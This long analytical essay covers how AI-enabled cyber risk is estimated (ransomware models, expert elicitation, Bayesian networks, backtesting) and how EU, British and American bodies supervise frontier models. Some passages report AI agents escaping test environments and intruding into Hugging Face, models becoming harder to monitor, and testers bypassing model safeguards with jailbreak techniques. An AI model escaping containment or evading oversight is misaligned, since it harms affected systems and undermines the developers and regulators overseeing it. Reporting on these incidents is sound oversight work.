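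They published the most detail about a scenario in which a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public website or other web software. The gang steals the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

The team estimated the number of such gangs by starting with an assumed 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. It assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those attacked firms of the right size, leaving 80. About 40% of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, leaving 32, and about 29% of the 32 got in through software flaws, leaving roughly 10. The team thought the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40.

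The team took the steps of the attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attack fails if any necessary step fails. The team's best guesses included a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then running malicious code and a 70% chance of then gaining wider control of the system. The chance of completing all the technical steps came to 6.4%.

The team estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery and not for the ransom. The baseline is therefore

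$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million per year.}$$

A security expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such a reviewer would notice bad figures, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. They report that he objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were correct.

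### How experts turn a test score into a change in risk

The next step is to estimate how AI changes each factor. No data link a model's test score to the number of attacks or their success rate, so the team relied on *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting estimates from specialists. An earlier pilot by members of the team, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), found little previous work that used this technique for AI risk.

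For the cyberattack study, the team used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model has to find, exploit or repair. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each task, it asked the experts how likely the gang would be to succeed at a given step of the attack if it had full use of an AI model and that task was the hardest the model could reliably complete.

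For each answer, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. They answered alone, discussed their reasons as a group and then answered again. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates in each round. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

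Nine people could not do this for all nine scenarios, so they worked only on the ransomware attack against smaller firms. For the other eight, the team used five versions of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to answer as a different kind of security specialist.

Finally, a computer combined the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. This produced a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure. Multiplying all the highest values would exaggerate the spread, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their highest at once.

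### What the cyberattack models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI available at the time than without AI. Fraudulent emails from amateurs showed the largest proportional increase in estimated harm. Depending on the scenario, AI mainly increased the number of attackers, their success rate or the damage.

The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline ranges. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same, so the method may have caused part of the fall.

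The table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware attacks on smaller firms.

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely value | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that can do every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the models of autumn 2025, the high estimate is almost 200 times the low one. When the team compared averages, it found an increase from AI, even though the most likely value of $103 million is nearly identical to the baseline of $102 million. Those two figures are not directly comparable, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution with a long upper tail.

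The human experts who worked on the same scenario thought AI would increase total harm far more than the simulated experts did. Their estimated increase could be more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chance of completing each step differed by less than 6% on average, but they disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. Differences of that size in several factors are enough to explain a large gap in the total.

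Neither group's answers were entirely consistent. One human expert's estimate for the world with AI was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model than from a less capable one, although they had been told that the more capable model could do everything the other could.

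The estimates also leave out defenders' responses to the new attacks, and they assume that attackers can get past any safeguards on the AI. Both probably push the figures up. But the experts may have given too little weight to rare attacks that do enormous damage, which would push the figures down. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them mainly so that others could find the estimates they disagree with.

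### Why it matters whether steps succeed together

Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success. Both succeed 25% of the time if the steps are independent, and 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. With ten such steps, the chance that all succeed is about 0.1% if they are independent, but still 50% if they always succeed or fail together.

Steps that depend on AI are probably correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at avoiding detection too, so the usual assumption that such factors are independent is "rarely justified". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), by Touzet and others on the SaferAI team behind the cyberattack study, makes a similar point about adding up separate probabilities of failure.

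A *Bayesian network* is a diagram that represents these connections. Each box stands for something uncertain, an arrow runs from one box to another that depends on it, and each box has a table of probabilities for every combination of the boxes that feed into it. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that a gang's AI model is skilled at hacking. If it is, each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, and if it isn't, each succeeds 10% of the time. Each step has an overall success rate of 50%, but the chance that both succeed is

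$$0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.41.$$

An assessor can also use the network to update the estimate when new evidence arrives. If the first step succeeds, the chance that the model is skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that the second step succeeds rises from 50% to 82%. The assessor could update the estimate in the same way after a capability test or a report of a real attack.

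Murray and colleagues also represent their scenarios as Bayesian networks, and they asked the experts to estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson and her team propose using the networks more broadly, to model the whole contest between attackers and defenders and calculate the probability that a threat exceeds the limit of what society will tolerate. A result above the limit could lead to an audit or a pause in the release of a model. The network would represent a company's defences separately, so an assessor could calculate how much a particular safeguard lowers the probability.

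So far this is only a proposal for how to build such models, and it would be hard to put into practice. If a box depends on three yes-or-no factors, someone has to supply eight probabilities for it, and with ten factors the number is 1,024. Each extra arrow makes the model more realistic but requires more estimates, which few people are qualified to give. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

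### Bands instead of exact numbers

If the estimates are so rough, an assessor may do better to report a range from a fixed list. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, takes this approach. Its assessors work through a model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do and which parts of society it could affect, instead of starting from a few chosen attacks. They trace how each could lead to harm, working forwards from the model and backwards from the damage. They consider harm from a model's incompetence as well as its skill, and record their assumptions and uncertainty.

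Murray and colleagues describe the formula that Wisakanto's team suggests for likelihood:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse, if it exists}) \times P(\text{harm, if misused}).$$

The assessor places the result in a band with defined odds and combines it with a level of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, on a ten-level scale of risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01, where 0.1 is the chance of misuse. Their product is 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100, which might fall in a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Another assessor who thought misuse half as likely would get 0.00045, which is in the same band. Assessors can therefore agree on a band even when their exact estimates differ. But a third assessor who put the chance of misuse at 0.12 would get 0.00108, which is in the next band up, although this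 estimate is only slightly higher than the first assessor's.

Unlike X's "medium" ratings, a band with defined odds makes a claim that later events could contradict.

Murray and colleagues consider the approach systematic but worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own method has the opposite weakness, since its results omit anything outside the nine chosen scenarios.

### What the people building these methods disagree about

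Murray, Jackson and Wisakanto all co-wrote the paper on the workshop with 22 experts, so the doubts in it about risk modelling come largely from people who want such modelling to succeed.

The workshop's participants did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk. If one team models an attack with an event tree and another uses a Bayesian network, they may find it hard to compare their results. Participants increasingly favoured building several models of the same risk, as climate scientists do, instead of looking for the right one. If the models give different estimates of the harm but one safeguard comes out ahead of another in all of them, a decision-maker can still use that ranking.

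They had no rule for how many scenarios are enough. Because any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are in effect lower limits on the total risk. A lower limit can justify concern, but a developer can't use one to prove that a model is safe. Cyberattacks are the easiest case because analysts share a catalogue of attackers' methods. No equivalent exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

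Adding detail to a scenario doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. When the data are poor, each extra step is another thing the experts have to guess, and the result may look more accurate than it is.

Few people understand both AI and, say, virology well enough to provide good estimates. Generalist forecasters with strong records might help, but nobody knows whether their skill extends to such technical questions. Language models are cheap and available in any number, but using them is partly circular because the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. A model capable enough to be dangerous might also be capable of giving misleading estimates.

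The models also go out of date. A typical one describes a likely attack on a fixed set of defences, but real attackers and defenders adapt to each other from month to month. Most participants thought the models should be updated after any substantial change, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. To make this possible, someone has to keep a list of every assumption and the evidence for it. In the ransomware scenario, for example, the total is directly proportional to the share of gangs that get in through software flaws (29%). If AI makes such flaws easier to find, that figure could be wrong within months.

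### Are such numbers worth having?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters can base a probability on how often similar events have happened or on a well-tested theory of what causes them, but have neither for human extinction caused by AI. They conclude that the published probabilities are personal judgements that look like measurements. They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can predict rare catastrophes well.

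Their argument is about extinction, and it applies less strongly to ransomware, which has thousands of past victims. But much of it applies to the most important step in the cyberattack models. Murray and colleagues concede that no objective data connect benchmark scores with changes in real attacks, so this step also relies on expert judgement. Biological weapons are closer to the extinction case because there have been few attacks to learn from. Researchers have had to start from questions such as how much the risk of an epidemic would grow if AI enabled more science students to make a dangerous virus.

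A number can also mislead people in ways that a vague description would not. An official who reads "$103 million a year" may forget that the estimates ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million, a developer could cite the most likely value to claim that its model was well below it, and a critic could cite the high estimate to claim that the model exceeded it.

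Defenders of risk models reply that people who refuse to estimate a risk still rely on an unstated estimate when they make decisions. A developer that releases a model because the risk is "acceptable" has judged the probable harm to be below some level, even if it never states the level. Outsiders cannot tell whether it expects one attack a century or one a year. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction using a word like "significantly" is very hard to prove wrong, whereas anyone can compare a predicted tenfold rise in damage with the losses reported in later years.

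They also point to aviation, where the American regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Engineers can use a limit like this to work out whether an extra safeguard is needed, but they can't use a limit on a model's capability in the same way, because it doesn't show how much the safeguard would reduce the harm.

The defenders are right that written estimates make disagreements easier to resolve. If two experts differ about the harm from ransomware, they can use the model to find that they agree on the chance of breaking in but not on the number of gangs, and then look for better evidence about gangs. If they argue only over whether the risk is "high" or "moderate", they don't know what evidence to look for. But the present ranges are much too wide for setting a limit in dollars, and others can check the numbers,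 as the defenders claim, only if someone collects the data needed.

### What backtesting would need

*Backtesting* means comparing a model's predictions with what happened. Forecasters of floods can do this with decades of records. For AI-enabled attacks, a fair test would require at least the following:

- a prediction with a date, a defined type of attack and a range, all fixed before the outcome is known;
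- counts of failed attacks as well as successful ones, since the model predicts a success rate;
- a consistent measure of the damage from year to year;
- evidence of whether the attackers used AI and how much it helped;
- an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

Little of this is available today. Victims often hide attacks to protect their reputation, and criminals don't report failed attacks. The usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI played a part in an attack. Even the size of ransoms is uncertain. In the sources Murray and colleagues used, one security company put the average payment at $2.73 million in 2024, and another put it at about $550,000 in early 2025. A third reported that the average had halved in a year, from $2 million to $1 million. If AI doubled the number of successful attacks in a year when the average ransom halved, the total paid would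 not change.

The comparison with a world without AI will become harder to make, because Jackson and colleagues expect attackers to use AI in more of their work. There may soon be no group of attackers that works without it.

A test would also need many predictions. Suppose the team published a 90% range for each of nine scenarios. If the ranges were well calibrated, about eight of the nine should contain the true result. But if the team was overconfident and its ranges contained the true result only 70% of the time, it would still have about a 20% chance of getting eight or nine right. One year of results could not reliably distinguish good ranges from bad ones, and the evidence is even weaker because the scenarios are not independent.

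Murray and colleagues made one rough check against real losses. If everyone who uses rented ransomware earned as much as the gangs in their scenario, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. A company that traces cryptocurrency payments reported $813 million for 2024. The figures are encouragingly close, but the number of criminals in the calculation was an assumption. The check also covers only the baseline, not the effect of AI.

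Until better records exist, researchers can test parts of a model separately. They can vary one factor at a time to find out which matter most, though a model whose results barely change can still be wrong. They can also run trials with people, as Hong and colleagues did for laboratory work. In the ransomware scenario, the most likely value for the chance of getting malicious code to run was 50% without AI and about 61% with the AI models of autumn 2025. By the usual statistical standards, a trial of this one step would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The total would be more than four times the number of people in Hong and colleagues' trial.

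## What experience regulators have

Researchers who model cyberattacks have to rely on what developers, victims and security companies choose to publish. But the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, examine the models, and fine companies that break the rules. By early December it had demanded documents but, as far as the public record shows, had not examined any models or fined any companies.

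### From an information request to a fine

The AI Act's duties for these developers began a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office collected information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office still prefers such talks, and the formal powers are for cases where they are not enough.

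| Power | What the Commission can do | Condition | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and other information | It needs them to check compliance | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it | The information was insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk at EU level | None announced |
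| Corrective measure (Article 93) | Require the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To require a reduction in systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that raised serious concern | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or through negligence | None announced |

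The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model without evaluating the model. But it needs an evaluation before it can make a developer reduce a systemic risk, so its ability to test models is important. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

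In March 2026 the Commission consulted on a draft regulation for conducting evaluations under the EU AI Act. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the draft lets the Commission ask for a model's source code and weights (its parameters) and sets criteria for choosing independent experts. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to several details of the draft. Its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) asks for exceptions to a 50-page limit on a company's written observations, and for more than one week to object when the Commission plans to disclose information that a company considers confidential.

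There is also a dispute about whether these powers cover a model that its developer is still testing, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers think the Act applies only to models on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing unless the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, the Commission could act on the Hugging Face intrusion, but perhaps not on a model that tried the same thing and failed to get out. Developers who sign the Code of Practice agree to assess risks during development, but signing is voluntary.

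### What the Commission has asked developers

Sources disagree about when the Commission sent its first formal requests. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed the requests by 26 August, saying the Commission had used its new powers that week, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

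The Commission sent one set of requests to some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name. It asked how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent a second set, on copyright, to more than 30 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

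The safety questions that Virkkunen described are about precautions, so officials can judge many of the answers without an agreed measure of risk, much as the Commission has done in its DSA cases. If a developer gives outside evaluators two days with a model when the Code suggests at least 20 business days, the AI Office can object without knowing how dangerous the model is.

The Commission later asked about specific incidents. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, reports that the two companies had told the Commission about the first incidents before the public heard of them. The Commission at first did not name the companies that had received its requests, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, in cash. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen later confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the Commission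 was examining OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the AI Office had asked both companies about the incidents. On 6 November the Commission sent them further questions about how many incidents had happened, which models were involved, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

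ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told four journalists in Lisbon why the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about AI incidents. Both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Without a complete count of incidents, a regulator cannot estimate how often they happen. It would also need the number of test runs, since three escapes in a thousand runs would suggest a much higher rate than three in a million.

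Some press reports call these requests an investigation. Virkkunen said that requests for information are the usual first step and that an investigation may follow. In early November the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August questions.

### Whether the AI Office has evaluated a model

The Commission does not appear to have completed an evaluation under Article 92. In September 2026 it was still building secure environments for testing advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In November three civil-society groups and their co-signatories urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, which they probably would not have done if the Commission had already announced one.

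In October, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express said it had taken the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, which implies that an EU body had tested it by then. That body may have been ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had offered ENISA access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A voluntary test would add to the EU's experience, but it would not involve the Commission's enforcement powers.

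The delay followed a June 2026 order by the US Department of Commerce that Anthropic suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for national security reasons, as The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports. An EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that the problem could arise again. The US government can still block access that the AI Act obliges an American company to grant.

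### Staff

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Virkkunen gave similar totals in a reply to a member of the European Parliament and said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New Indian Express put the total at about 125 in October. The totals may differ because they include different groups of staff.

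The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's budget for 2027. If all 38 people joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 staff. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its estimate may be high. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, also thinks the AI Office has far too few people for the risks it supervises.

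The need is greatest where the office has to check developers' claims. In the November letter, Pour Demain and other groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on the computing power used in training and the results of evaluations. An official can read a declaration in a few hours, but repeating a developer's tests takes specialists, hardware and several weeks.

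### Outside experts

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. After an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model without first showing that the developer's answers were insufficient.

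The alert could remedy the weaknesses of the compute threshold, because the panel could draw attention to a dangerous model that falls below it. The law requires the panel to give its reasons but does not set a score that a model has to reach.

The AI Office also wants to grade the outside evaluators on whom the Code relies. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The system would rate evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts raised questions and concerns, including some about how to score independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the resulting report, published on 21 October, as the AI Office's current views, which may change.

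The criteria of expertise and independence can conflict. The people who know a developer's models best have often worked for that developer or been paid by it. Few qualified evaluators may be left if the AI Office demands complete financial independence, but outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable result if the evaluator earns most of its income from one developer.

A more basic question is how much evaluators should be able to see. In an *embedded evaluation*, outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access to internal models, systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on this approach in January 2027. It asks, among other things:

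- whether evaluators should see training data, records of internal use and models that the company has not released;
- whether they should stay continuously or come back at intervals;
- on what grounds a company may delay or black out their findings, and for how long;
- who should grade them.

By the time of the workshop, developers will have had systemic-risk duties for about 17 months. The AI Office is still asking what a good evaluation of this kind looks like, so it has no settled method to impose. Its question about publication is practical, since OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. The AI Office is sensible to ask, because the people who have run such evaluations know more about them than it does. Before its enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission similarly called its regulatory thinking about AI agents "only preliminary" and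 sought outside contractors to evaluate the agents' safety.

### The British and American institutes

Two other public bodies have more experience testing AI models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States set up a similar institute within the Department of Commerce and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Neither body licenses models, so developers don't need its approval to release them. To test unreleased models, both bodies depend on agreements with the developers.

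In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint pre-release test of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. Publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes warned that their results were preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

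The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 models. One measure is how long specialists need to find a general way past a model's safeguards against biological misuse. This time rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The measure has a clear unit and is close to what an attacker experiences. But it depends on the testers' skill, and a better team might have needed only two hours for the second model. The institute found such a method for every system it tested.

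CAISI could test China's DeepSeek models without the company's cooperation because anyone can download them. In September 2025 it reported that when testers used a common trick to get past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The gap is too large to be chance, but part of CAISI's mission is to represent American interests abroad, so a second team should repeat such comparisons.

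The institutes can report a danger, but they cannot fine a company or withdraw its model. Their governments may have other ways to intervene, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic shows. A developer can also limit what it shows the institutes, at least for models it does not release. The AI Office has a legal right to examine models but much less experience doing so than the institutes.

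### What financial authorities know about AI

Financial supervisors also face this problem, because the banks and insurers they oversee now use AI models. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitor this use, and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes their efforts as still at an early stage.

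The authorities had no agreed definition of AI. Some used the one in the AI Act or a similar one from the OECD, some had their own, and a few had none. The firms they surveyed also categorized the same things differently. For example, some banks call a supplier's model that they have modified "third-party", while others call it "internally developed". If ten banks adapted the same supplier's model and half used each label, a survey would show only five depending on an outside supplier, even though a fault in the original model could affect all ten.

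Regulators also found it hard to judge how critical a model is. A bank can manage for a week without AI that summarises meetings, but perhaps not for a day without AI that approves payments. Only a few authorities asked about this, and the Financial Stability Board doubts that surveys are enough, because the answer depends on how the model fits into each firm's operations. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data every year, and none did so more often. Only a few collected data on whether AI leads many firms to trade the same way at once, which could cause a common shock.

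Proxies fill some of the gaps. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and researchers can count patents. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. But a patent count measures what a bank invents, and a bank that invents nothing may depend more heavily on a single supplier than a bank with hundreds of patents.

These supervisors are experienced and have a legal right to question the firms, so inexperience cannot explain all their difficulties. On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and Governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI. He called its possible effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern and asked governments to support safe release as a priority, according to the Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks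 arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). The Board was still considering what steps it could take.

### The comparison with bank supervision

| | Bank supervision | Supervision of AI models in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Years of practice | The Basel Committee dates from 1974 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Routine data | Balance sheets and regular reports in a fixed format, including the 13 Basel indicators | Developers' own reports, incident reports and answers to requests, with no common risk figures |
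| Staff | Well over 1,000 at the European Central Bank for more than 100 large banks, plus national supervisors | 72 in the AI Office's compliance and safety teams |
| Failures observed | 51 among listed American banks in the data of Acharya and colleagues alone | Several intrusions by AI agents, mostly during tests |

The staffing gap between the AI Office and the European Central Bank is smaller per company than in total. If 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk duties, as the Code's expert drafters assumed, the AI Office's two teams have between 5 and 14 people for each. The European Central Bank has roughly ten or more for each large bank, before counting national supervisors. The AI Office's teams also have other work, such as the copyright questions to more than 30 companies, so their true ratio is lower. Hiring another hundred people would reduce the staffing gap within a year or two,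 but it would not give the office fifty years of practice.

Regulators need data on past failures to test their measures of risk. Bank supervisors could compare their indicators with what later happened to hundreds of banks. The AI Office has only a few incidents from a few companies, and by the time anyone has analysed an incident, the developer has usually changed its models and safeguards. Long experience does not guarantee success. American supervisors knew about the weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank's contingency plan more than a year before the bank failed.

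### What carries over from other fields

The Commission already had relevant experience in August 2026, having supervised very large platforms since 2023. European authorities have also tested and recalled dangerous products for decades, and many of the AI Office's safety staff come from cybersecurity.

How much this experience helps depends on the task. An official who has questioned TikTok about its recommendation system knows how to protect business secrets, write a request that a company's lawyers cannot easily evade, and prepare a decision that will survive in court. These skills carry over almost completely. A cybersecurity specialist can retrace how an agent got out of a test environment and judge whether the developer should have closed the gap, which may be the most useful experience for the incidents of summer 2026.

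Experience with product safety is only limited help in assessing language models. An inspector who tests a phone charger measures its temperature, compares the result with a limit in a published standard, and can usually assume that other chargers from the same production line will behave similarly. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, its developer may change it the following month, and no standard limits how much help it may give someone who wants to make a biological virus. Cybersecurity staff may not be qualified to judge that kind of help, or a model's ability to manipulate voters.

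The Commission is inexperienced at estimating how likely and how large a harm is, but it is better able to deal with poor precautions, late reports and missing documents than the charge of inexperience suggests. The AI Office could gain some of the missing experience fairly quickly by evaluating a model that the British institute has already tested. If the two teams worked separately and then compared results, they would learn how closely two competent public bodies agree about the same model.

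## Why no common method has formed and whether one can

If the AI Office and the British institute tested the same model and got different results, neither could point to a method that the other had to accept. Inexperience explains part of this, but financial supervisors have decades of practice and economists still dispute how to measure systemic risk in banking. A fuller explanation has five premises:

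1. Assessors do not agree on what they are measuring.
2. They have observed few systemic events.
3. They therefore cannot check their estimates against outcomes.
4. The companies under assessment hold most of the data.
5. Products change so quickly that methods go out of date.

On this account, no method is generally accepted because none has been fairly tested. Some of the premises are weaker than others, though, and a new law or a bigger budget could fix some of the problems they describe.

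### What assessors are measuring

Palumbo finds that "systemic" in EU law can describe a risk that comes from a large technical system or one that threatens a system in society. Suppose a platform wrongly deletes 1,000 lawful posts, which come either from 1,000 people across the EU or all from the only independent news site in a small language. An assessor looking for violations of individual rights counts 1,000 in both cases, while one looking for damage to public debate finds the second case much worse. Palumbo assumes that the laws cover both kinds of risk, but thinks legislators and regulators still have to choose what the duty is for. He also points out that no unified theory explains how society works as one interconnected system, so nobody can derive the right measure from theory.

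Some researchers in this field find the vagueness less of a problem. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, worked through real cases with outside researchers and found that many of their difficulties were practical, not conceptual. They could supply useful evidence about possible systemic risks without an agreed definition. Banking supports this finding, since the Basel Committee has a working score even though economists still argue about the definition.

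Marsh's finding reduces the obstacle, but mostly for researchers who study one harm at a time. A regulator comparing two companies needs both to have measured the same thing. About a year and a half after Marsh's report, *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) was still proposing a research agenda for identifying systemic risks.

### The convergence problem

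The philosopher Michele Loi and his co-authors Fabbri and Ferrario doubt that more research will produce a common method. According to Hacker and colleagues, they argue that researchers can legitimately model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, depending on their discipline, methods and data sources, and that neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to make these models converge. Loi and his co-authors call this the *convergence problem*.

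In a hypothetical case, a video app's recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees next, favours one candidate before an election. Four competent assessors might study it as follows (the results are invented for illustration).

| Assessor | What they measure | How they measure it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | What the app recommends | Test accounts that imitate voters | The candidate's share of recommendations is three times his share of uploads |
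| Political scientist | Changes in votes | An experiment in which some users get an unranked feed | The candidate gains 0.3 percentage points |
| Risk engineer | The chance that an organised group manipulates the ranking | A fault tree of the app's defences | 1 in 20 per election |
| Lawyer | Interference with people's rights | The app's design and the case law | A breach, with no number |

All four could be right. The political scientist will conclude that the ranking may have decided the election if the candidate wins by 0.2 points, and that it changed nothing important if he loses by ten. The computer scientist's ratio is three in both cases. The lawyer may find a breach even if nobody voted differently. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* treats recommender systems partly as a question of people's autonomy, and notes a tension between the interests of individual users and the DSA's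 focus on society-wide effects.

The assessors would also disagree about the remedy. The company could limit the candidate's share of recommendations to his share of uploads, which would bring the computer scientist's ratio down to one. The lawyer might object that the limit interferes with his supporters' free expression. The engineer might find that it rewards uploading more videos, which an organised group can easily do.

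One reply is that these are steps in a single causal chain. Manipulation changes what the app recommends, recommendations change opinions, and opinions change votes, so a risk model could multiply the steps together as the cyberattack models do. This would resolve much of the disagreement between the engineer, the computer scientist and the political scientist. But somebody has to decide where the chain ends, and they cannot learn from more data about voters whether votes are the right place to stop. If the chain ends with votes, the result leaves out the lawyer's breach.

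### Rare events and missing checks

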